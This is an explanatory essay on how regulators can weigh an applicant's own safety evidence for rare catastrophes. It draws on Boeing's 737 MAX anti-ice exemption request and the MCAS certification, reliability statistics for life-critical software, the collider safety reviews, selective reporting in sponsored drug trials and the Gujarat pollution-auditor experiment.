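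Staffing may matter more. According to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Jared Huffman's office, the administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent while making the new agency responsible for leasing seabed minerals. Lawmakers have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. The Interior Department says the merger will reduce overhead and make better use of its experts. It has told the new agency's director to expand the inspection programme and report on the results by July 2027.

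## Boeing's exemption request and the assumed pilot response

In November 2023 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to let a new airliner, the 737 MAX 7, enter passenger service with a known defect. If pilots left the engine anti-ice system on too long in dry air, the inlet at the front of an engine could overheat and break up. Boeing proposed to rely on pilots to switch the system off in time until it had a permanent fix. It withdrew the request two months later, before the FAA ruled on it. The FAA had accepted a similar assumption when it approved flight-control software for the MAX 8, based on a Boeing assessment that expected pilots to react quickly if the software went wrong. Two MAX 8 crashes then killed 346 people.

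### An inlet that could overheat

The anti-ice system sends hot air from the engine into the inlet to keep ice from forming. Older 737s have metal inlets, so a pilot who forgets to turn the system off wastes energy but damages nothing. The MAX has carbon-composite inlets. According to ch-aviation, the FAA received a report in June 2023 that more than five minutes of use in dry air could heat the inlet's inner wall past its design limit at certain combinations of altitude, temperature and engine power.

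The FAA responded in August with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023), which prohibited pilots of MAX jets already in service from using the system unless they were in icing conditions or expected them. The FAA warned that debris from a broken inlet could pierce the cabin beside passengers in window seats, or damage the wing or tail badly enough for the pilots to lose control, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules to*. In 2018, a broken fan blade destroyed the casing around an engine on an older Southwest Airlines 737, and debris killed a passenger.

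The order let the MAX 8 and MAX 9 keep flying. But the FAA had not yet certified the MAX 7, and it can't certify a design that breaks its safety rules without granting an exemption.

### What the FAA requires

Section 11.81 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires applicants to explain in their petition why an exemption would benefit the public. According to SAFE (2011), a guide for pilots, they must also show either that the exemption "would not adversely affect safety" or that it would provide at least as much safety as the rule. The FAA's web page *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking* mentions only the second option, an equivalence test.

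Several of the rules Boeing wanted relief from concern how often a dangerous failure may happen. FAA guidance grades failures by their effects and sets an approximate frequency limit for each grade.

| Grade | Typical effect | Required rarity | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
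| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

A fleet of 2,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 167 years to fly a billion hours. "Extremely improbable" therefore means that nobody expects the failure to happen even once while the fleet is in service. Separately, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so an applicant has to show that something else would prevent the accident after the first failure.

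### Boeing's argument

Boeing asked for an exemption until May 31, 2026, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023). Boeing admitted that the anti-ice system could damage the inlet. In a January 2024 Aviation Week article, *FAA Faces Tough Choice On Latest 737-7 Exemption Request*, Broderick counted six regulations that the design partly failed to meet. For four of them, Boeing argued that the inlet would break up only after "multiple, independent system failures during specific operational and environmental conditions", which its own quantitative risk assessment found extremely improbable.

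For the other two regulations, Boeing relied on the service record. The MAX had flown more than 6.5 million hours since 2017, and nobody had reported parts coming off an aircraft because of an overheated inlet. This is useful evidence, partly because pilots had no five-minute limit for most of those hours. Some of them presumably left the system on in dry air without losing an inlet, so the dangerous conditions must be fairly uncommon.

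But 6.5 million hours is less than one percent of a billion, far too few to demonstrate a one-in-a-billion rate from experience alone. Boeing's claim also covered only parts that had come off, and an inlet could have overheated and weakened without breaking. The FAA had received no reports of overheating in service either, according to Fortune (2024), but the cockpit has no alert for it, so a crew would have had little to report. Boeing said inspections for damaged inlets were under way.

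Third, Boeing argued that the MAX 7 would be no less safe than the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which were already carrying passengers, because its crews would follow the same instructions. Finally, Boeing promised to use the exemption period to certify a redesigned system and install it on every MAX.

The comparison with the MAX 8 and MAX 9 is true but doesn't establish equivalence, because the FAA's test compares the exempted aircraft with one that meets the rules, and those two models had the same defect. John Cox, a pilot and safety consultant, thought the agency's order was probably the best compromise for the MAX 8 and MAX 9, because the alternative was to ground them. The MAX 7 wasn't carrying passengers yet, so it didn't need to be grounded, and Cox recommended that the FAA refuse Boeing's request.

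### Is a forgetful pilot a failure?

The Foundation for Aviation Safety, which former Boeing manager Ed Pierson set up after the MAX crashes, filed its objections on Christmas Eve, two days before the comment period closed. It said a break-up required only one failure, a crew forgetting to turn off the system. It also argued that Boeing was using a probability calculation to get around a rule that assumes the single failure has already happened.

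Boeing and the foundation partly disagreed about what counts as a failure. Boeing's calculation apparently required several pieces of equipment to fail. Joe Jacobsen, a retired FAA engineer who advises the foundation, said the petition offered no evidence for this, and another retired FAA engineer, Mike Dostert, said he couldn't see the multiple failures. The foundation's account agrees better with the FAA's August order, which described an ordinary system left on for more than five minutes in the wrong weather. Cold, dry or thin air is a condition of flight, so the hazard's dependence on it does not count as a second safeguard.

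The risk estimate also depends heavily on how often pilots leave the system on too long. Suppose a crew does this once in every 1,000 flight hours. To keep the risk of a break-up below one in a billion per flight hour, fewer than one in a million of those lapses could coincide with the other conditions needed to destroy an inlet. The conditions might be that rare, but Boeing would have to show that they are, and that they are no more common on flights where crews forget to turn the system off.

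Pilots had reasons to expect lapses. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, said it was "not uncommon" for crews on other aircraft to leave anti-ice on by mistake. The trade publication The Air Current reported that Tajer, while commanding a MAX 8, stuck a yellow note above a cockpit display to remind himself of the five-minute limit. Cox also pointed to the opposite mistake. A crew flying in and out of cloud tops has to keep switching the system on and off. If the crew gets distracted and leaves it off, ice can build up on the inlet and go into the engine when someone turns the heat back on.

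Duckworth (2024), who chaired the Senate subcommittee on aviation safety, called the design "a single point of failure subject to human error" in a letter to the FAA's administrator. She added that an exemption would weaken Boeing's incentive to put safety ahead of short-term profit. An FAA manager who had signed off on other MAX exemptions also opposed this one, according to Broderick's sources.

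Boeing replied that it was developing a long-term solution and would test it thoroughly before the FAA reviewed it. This reply addressed the complaint that Boeing was ignoring the defect, but not the risk in the years before the solution arrived.

### Would the deadline have held?

The foundation worried that the FAA would extend the exemption after granting it, and Boeing's 767 freighter was a good example of that risk. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the FAA tightened its rules on wiring near fuel tanks. In 2012 Boeing asked for an exemption for the 767 and got three years to develop a compliant system. In 2014 it asked for relief until 2019, when it expected to stop making the commercial version, and in 2017 it asked for relief until the end of 2027.

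Dostert, then evaluating the request for the FAA, objected in writing that Boeing was already building a fully compliant military tanker on the same production line. The agency granted the exemption anyway. Boeing had justified the request partly by low production, forecasting about 11 freighters a year, or roughly 90 in total. By the end of 2023, it had delivered 94 in five years and had orders for another 27.

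Boeing withdrew the MAX 7 petition on January 29, 2024, five days after Duckworth's letter and about three weeks after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. The blowout was unrelated to the anti-ice system but probably made the exemption harder for the FAA to grant. Boeing said it would build an engineering solution into the aircraft during certification, Airways reported.

The solution took longer than Boeing had told the FAA it would. Its first redesign was unsuccessful, and in July 2025 the company moved the expected certification to 2026, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing evaluated several designs before choosing one. Formal flight trials had just begun when The Air Current (2026) reported on them in April. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on August 3 and made the redesigned system a condition of certification (FAA, 2026).

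The exemption would have expired on May 31, about nine weeks before that approval. Unless Boeing had worked faster with an exemption than without one, it would have needed an extension, and it would also have had to modify every MAX 7 already in service. By this measure, the critics were right to doubt the deadline.

Certifying the MAX 7 without waiting for the fix would have had some benefits, though. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7* reported that Boeing had built about 30 MAX 7s by the time of certification, as estimated by the aviation data company Cirium, and Southwest had waited years for them. Far more MAX 8s and MAX 9s were still flying with the original system, so a few dozen more aircraft would have added little to the total risk. The stronger reason to refuse the exemption was that it kept up Boeing's incentive to fix the inlet, since Boeing couldn't sell two of its models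 to passenger airlines until it did, and the fix would also benefit the jets already flying.

Boeing said in its *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) that it had discovered rare conditions that could overheat the system "without either pilot intervention or changes to the design". This is close to what the critics said in 2023, since it implies that the pilot's action was the only protection in the original design.

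The FAA has been willing to grant exemptions for the MAX. Broderick reports in *Boeing Granted Exemption On 737-7 Yaw Damper Software* that the agency gave Boeing 42 months to bring the MAX 7's yaw damper software into line with current rules. The yaw damper steadies the aircraft's side-to-side movement. The Air Line Pilots Association had asked the FAA to refuse the request and finish certifying the system before the aircraft entered service.

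### MCAS and the four-second pilot

The software behind the two crashes went through ordinary certification. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

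In Boeing's early design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS, and it could activate again after the pilots had countered it.

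Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it, with a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure, so Boeing could use one sensor. If Boeing had assumed slower pilots and rated the failure catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have required a different design.

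Boeing had evidence that four seconds was too short. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the crashes, reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. A test pilot in a simulator is probably better prepared than an airline crew that has never heard of MCAS and is dealing with several other alarms, as the crew of the Lion Air jet that crashed in October 2018 was. Boeing had disclosed the system by the time the Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in March 2019, but that crew faced a similar confusion of warnings.

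### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing had decided how to describe the software at a meeting in June 2013, and Duckworth attached the minutes to her letter. An employee had complained that every "new buzzword" cost the company and airlines money through changes to manuals and training. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might increase the "certification and training impact". Boeing would therefore describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabilizer, and use the name MCAS only internally.

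Boeing chose the description at least partly to avoid extra work, although it had some basis in what the two functions have in common. It became more misleading when the company made MCAS more powerful in 2016. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in its certification documents. It also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have demanded a closer review of the new use of the stabilizer if they had known the full details. The House committee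 blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient.

The exemption process handled the anti-ice defect much better than certification handled MCAS. Boeing had to name publicly the rules it was breaking and describe the hazard, so within weeks pilots and retired engineers had found and criticized its assumption about how crews would respond. With MCAS, the aircraft officially complied with every rule and there was no public petition. The assumption about crews was in a technical assessment that few people outside Boeing read.

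### When the applicant's employees act for the regulator

The minutes also record that a Boeing "AR" agreed to the plan for describing MCAS. An AR, or authorised representative, is a company employee who does certification work for the FAA. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer appoint ARs to check designs against the rules and approve some of those designs.

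Regulators rely on self-submitted evidence for reasons of cost and expertise. For the same reasons, the FAA goes further and delegates some of the judging to the applicant's employees. The person who agreed to the Speed Trim description worked for Boeing but had a duty to the FAA. The Joint Authorities panel heard of signs that Boeing put undue pressure on some of the employees in this role.

Congress tried to fix this with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. It lets the agency approve the company employees who represent it and forbids companies to interfere with their work. For critical design features, the FAA must also validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the decision. That last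 provision addresses the error in the MCAS assessment most directly, because someone outside the company has to check whether pilots can realistically respond in four seconds.

More work by the FAA doesn't guarantee a cautious decision. According to Duckworth, senior managers overruled more than six of the agency's experts who wanted the MAX to have backup rudder cables in case engine debris cut the main ones. Similarly, the FAA granted the 767 freighter exemption after hearing Dostert's objection.

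The 2020 act required modern crew-alerting systems but exempted aircraft certified by the end of 2022. When it became clear that the MAX 7 and MAX 10 would miss the deadline, Boeing's chief executive threatened to cancel the MAX 10, and Congress changed the law to exempt both models. The Columbian reported that the Allied Pilots Association had opposed an extension and rejected Boeing's argument that keeping the older cockpit would be safer because it avoided confusion.

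In exchange, Boeing has to add protections against false angle readings and a way to silence erroneous stall and overspeed warnings. Newly certificated 737s must have the improvements from October 2027, and existing MAX jets by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. These deadlines don't cover the anti-ice retrofit, which is a separate programme.

The FAA says it performed or directly reviewed significant parts of the MAX 7 work, including the safety assessments and the human factors study. In October 2026 it certified the MAX 10, the first airliner to go through the full requirements of the 2020 act. Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* noted that Boeing has also recently regained the power to certify individual aircraft. That power concerns whether each aircraft leaving the factory is fit to fly under the approved design,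 so a correctly built MAX could pass even if its design required too much of its pilots.

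## How much an applicant's evidence can prove about a rare catastrophe

An applicant can offer a clean record as evidence, such as Boeing's 6.5 million flight hours without a reported inlet break-up. Simple statistics show how much such a record can prove, and when the accident is rare enough, that is usually too little. The applicant can add a theoretical argument that the accident won't happen, or evidence that the design contains no faults, but both can be wrong in ways the applicant's figures don't account for. The applicant also decides which results the regulator sees.

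### Testing without a failure

Suppose a system has the same small chance, p, of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent for some value of p, a clean run would be surprising, so a tester who sees one can reject that value with 95 percent confidence. The largest value that survives is

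p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly minus 3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

By this rule, 6.5 million hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 2.2 million per hour. To show that it is below one in a billion, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 2,000 airliners would take about 500 years to fly that many hours, and if one failure occurred in that time, three billion hours would no longer be enough.

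In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli analyzed a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails about once in ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

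Running inputs faster than they arrive in service shortens testing only for some systems. If a program handles one input a month in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 16 days of testing. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers can't run them much faster than in service.

Even if developers fix faults as they find them and project the improvement forward, testing can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the ten-hour target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

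Testing brings diminishing returns because the worst faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report data from a military-style command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and being confident that it hasn't requires running the system for a long time again.

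Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and then watches it run for some period without failing, should give even odds that it will run for the same period again. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and claims that it will typically run for a million hours before failing must therefore be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

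A regulator can reasonably set the one-in-a-billion target even though no test can confirm that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system failing once in a billion hours would have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so a looser target would be hard to defend. The NASA paper *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital flight controls, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

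Testing is more useful when the reliability target is modest. Three thousand trials without a failure are good evidence for a failure rate below one in a thousand, provided that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much less reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one setting to another. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. He thinks quantifying it is unlikely to be practical in every case.

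### When the argument itself is wrong

An applicant who can't test for long enough can calculate the risk instead, as EPA's applicants do with their 10,000-year models. A calculation can produce a figure as small as one in a billion from a few pages of work. But that figure is the chance of a catastrophe if the calculation is sound, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a regulator needs to know the chance of a catastrophe, full stop. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the two are related by

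P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the applicant's argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of the catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the reviewer's two guesses gives 1 in 100,000. Adding the applicant's figure barely changes this, so the total risk is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times what the applicant claimed. The total would hardly change even if the applicant refined its calculation and got 1 in a trillion, because almost all of the total comes from the reviewer's guesses.

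The formula also applies to an impossibility test. An applicant who proves that an accident is impossible has shown that P(X|A) is zero, but the second half of the formula remains.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another study found that about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Doctors and nurses get drug doses wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a wrong dose could kill the patient.

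A safety calculation can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium in the bomb, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues count this as a failure of the model, since the designers understood the underlying physics. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory itself was incomplete: nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. A bounding analysis protects against inputs that turn out worse than expected, such as more permeable rock, but not against a missing process, because the analyst can't choose an unfavourable value for something that isn't in the model.

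### The collider safety reviews

Physicists faced an extreme version of this problem when critics suggested that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars still exist.

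A 1999 analysis put the chance of a catastrophe below two in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

The argument turned out to have a gap. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Lucky survivors in a dangerous universe would see much the same evidence. The repaired argument gave a lower risk, less than one in a trillion a year, so the flaw did no harm. But capable reviewers had approved an incomplete argument about whether the Earth could be destroyed.

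The worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it might create dangerous black holes. Most physicists expected any that formed to evaporate at once, but Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano didn't rely on that alone in their 2008 safety analysis. They argued that several different theories predict evaporation, that a black hole that failed to evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and that black holes that neither evaporated nor kept their charge would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each argument covers part of the risk that remains if the previous one fails.

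Even so, they did not think the analysis was enough. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, limiting expected deaths to 1,000 would require the chance of destroying the Earth to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume that without a separate argument.

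Physicists had not published any probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Mangano spoke of one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should handle such claims. A judge could not do much with that figure, because nobody can be that sure the argument behind it is correct.

Critics reasonably object that nobody knows the value of P(X|not A), the weakest number in the formula. For a collider, this is the probability that it destroys the Earth if the safety argument is wrong. A reviewer who puts it at 1 in 100 gets a total ten times higher than one who puts it at 1 in 1,000, and neither can show that the other is mistaken. An opponent could therefore block any project by picking a large value. Ord and colleagues partly answer this by noting that some activities, such as dropping a pencil,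 have no plausible way of causing a catastrophe, so we have no more reason to fear doing them than not doing them. But regulators will rarely see such an easy case.

The formula is more useful for deciding what evidence to ask for next. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation independently, finding a separate argument for the same conclusion, and having a "red team" argue that the risk is real. They also suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. All of these reduce the chance of an undetected flaw. Applicants usually respond to a sceptical regulator by adding more unfavourable assumptions to the same model, which mostly doesn't reduce that chance.

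### Confidence that a system has no faults

Software doesn't wear out, and a program with no relevant design faults will never fail because of one, however long it runs. An applicant might therefore try to show that its program is perfect instead of estimating its failure rate. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* defines a perfect program as one that never fails in operation with respect to the critical safety claims, though it may still be slow or annoying.

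Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can give it a probability, called a prior because it comes before the operating evidence. Suppose the prior is 90 percent, and that if the program is imperfect it fails about once in 1,000 hours. A program that bad has only a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 5,000 hours, whereas a perfect one always survives. After 5,000 clean hours,

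chance of perfection = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.007) ≈ 99.9 percent

If the imperfect program instead fails only once in a million hours, it would almost certainly pass the test too, so the chance of perfection stays at about 90 percent. The failure-free hours rule out only faults that cause frequent failures.

Combining prior confidence that the program is perfect with testing is still better than testing alone. With 90 percent prior confidence and 5,000 clean hours, the chance of failure in the next hour is at most about 1 in 120,000, whatever the failure rate of an imperfect version. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion would put it at about 1 in 5,000. The gain is much larger over a long period, because the program has at least a 90 percent chance of never failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that meeting the one-in-a-billion target also leaves about a 10 percent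 chance of a failure somewhere in the fleet over 30 years. Reaching 90 percent confidence that a program is perfect sounds much easier than testing it for three billion hours.

The same idea helps when a safety system has two channels, either of which can prevent the accident. It is tempting to multiply their failure rates, but this is valid only if they fail independently, and they often don't. Separate teams make similar mistakes, and an input that defeats one program is likely to be a difficult one for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel that engineers assume has faults, backed up by a channel so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain that the chance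 of both failing is then no more than

chance that the complex channel fails × chance that the simple channel is imperfect

This holds even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does. If the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. An engineer could plausibly support each of the first two figures, but 100,000 might be far too many demands to test.

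All of this depends on the prior, which the applicant has an incentive to set high. The prior could come from the developer's track record. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the assessor started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will succeed at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes in a row give 92 percent, and reaching 99 percent would take 98. The new system also has to resemble the old ones, and engineers have no agreed way to measure that. Few developers could show that their earlier systems were reliable enough to count as successes.

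Mathematical proof is a better source of evidence than testing because it covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tried. However, people and software tools make mistakes in proofs, and a proof applies to a formal model of the program and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Littlewood and Strigini expected that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no case where this had happened.

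Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert opinion to remain important because claims about safety are rarely certain. A regulator can accept that and still require that the expert not work for the applicant and explain where the 90 percent figure came from.

### Filing only the good results

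The calculations so far assume that the regulator sees everything. Suppose that an unsafe system has a 5 percent chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the applicant runs the test 20 times, independently, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

The applicant could then submit only the one pass, a genuine result from a properly run test. It would look like strong evidence, because an unsafe system fails that test 95 percent of the time. An applicant can get the same effect unintentionally by finding a reason to discard each failed run, such as a loose sensor or an operator's mistake, and never checking the passing runs for similar problems.

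If an applicant runs a test 20 times and passes once, full disclosure lets the regulator see the 19 failures. Pre-registration means that the applicant files its plan before testing, including the version of the system, the number of runs, the pass mark and the grounds for discarding a run, so it can't decide afterwards that a failure didn't count. Regulators need both, because a company could register one plan and quietly run another, or disclose every result after choosing a convenient definition of success. Neither would reveal private rehearsals before the plan is filed, which are especially tempting with AI capability tests because each run costs little.

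Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a party with an interest in the result pays for the research. The Cochrane Collaboration, which specialises in careful summaries of medical evidence, has reviewed this research more than once. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that a Cochrane review of 48 papers found industry-sponsored studies more likely to show that a product worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial. A later Cochrane review, from 2017, combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, reached much the same conclusions as earlier reviews.

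The pattern persists in the 409 industry-sponsored trials covered by *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Sponsors often control the data as well. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in The Lancet and found only one in which academic authors had entered the data without involvement from the sponsor or its contractor.

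Selective reporting would produce this kind of gap, but these comparisons don't prove that the sponsors distorted anything. A company may be good at picking drugs that work, and it has little reason to pay for a large trial of one it expects to fail. A regulator who sees only the finished study can't tell the two explanations apart.

The 409 trials also give a small reason for caution about the remedies, because they show no sign that publishing the protocol was enough to remove the sponsor's advantage. Results favoured the sponsor in 90 percent of the trials whose full protocol was available and in 84 percent of the rest. The difference could easily be chance, and publishing a protocol with the results is a weaker safeguard than registering it beforehand.

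### The Gujarat experiment

Governments often try to solve the problem by requiring an outside auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat did so in 1996 for heavily polluting factories, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to test whether changing those arrangements would change what the auditors reported.

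The experiment covered all 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat subject to this kind of audit. Most made textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. An auditor visited each factory three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the regulator.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the fee to accuracy. Auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned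 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced checks at a sample of factories under the old system and found that auditors there had often reported false readings. Auditors had reported 7 percent of factories above the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

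The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution when the factory wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that the factories' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in waste water and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The way the regulator used its penalties probably explains this. It rarely closed a factory or cut off its power for a small violation but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from accurate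 reports.

Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the package mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had introduced the other changes together. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the measured fall in pollution, and limiting the influence of extreme readings cuts the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14. Two years may also be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding. The researchers roughly estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits.

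The Gujarat result applies only partly to rare catastrophes. A college could check an auditor's reading there by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but no similar measurement can confirm that an accident has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Regulators could still check much of the evidence behind such a claim. An independent party could rebuild a test specimen, as the NRC planned to do with Thermo-Lag, or rerun a random fifth of an applicant's simulations. Assigning reviewers at random is harder in a specialised field. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but a regulator that needs an expert in a new reactor or flight-control system may find that all the qualified people have worked for the applicant.

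### The applicant knows its system best

Companies can reasonably reply that their engineers understand the system better than any outsider, and that an independent auditor picked at random may miss a flaw that a designer would spot in minutes. The companies also face fines, lawsuits or prison if they lie to a regulator, and a catastrophe would be ruinous for them too.

The knowledge of the applicant's engineers is a good reason to keep them involved, but it helps the regulator only if they pass it on. House investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about a Boeing test pilot's slow response to MCAS.

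Liability is a weaker check on applicants' claims when the accident is rare. Suppose a company claims that its plant has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of disaster each year, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The plant still has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, so nobody will have reason to question the claim. By the time anyone does, the managers who signed it may have retired. A prosecutor would also have to show that the managers lied, and they may only have been too optimistic.

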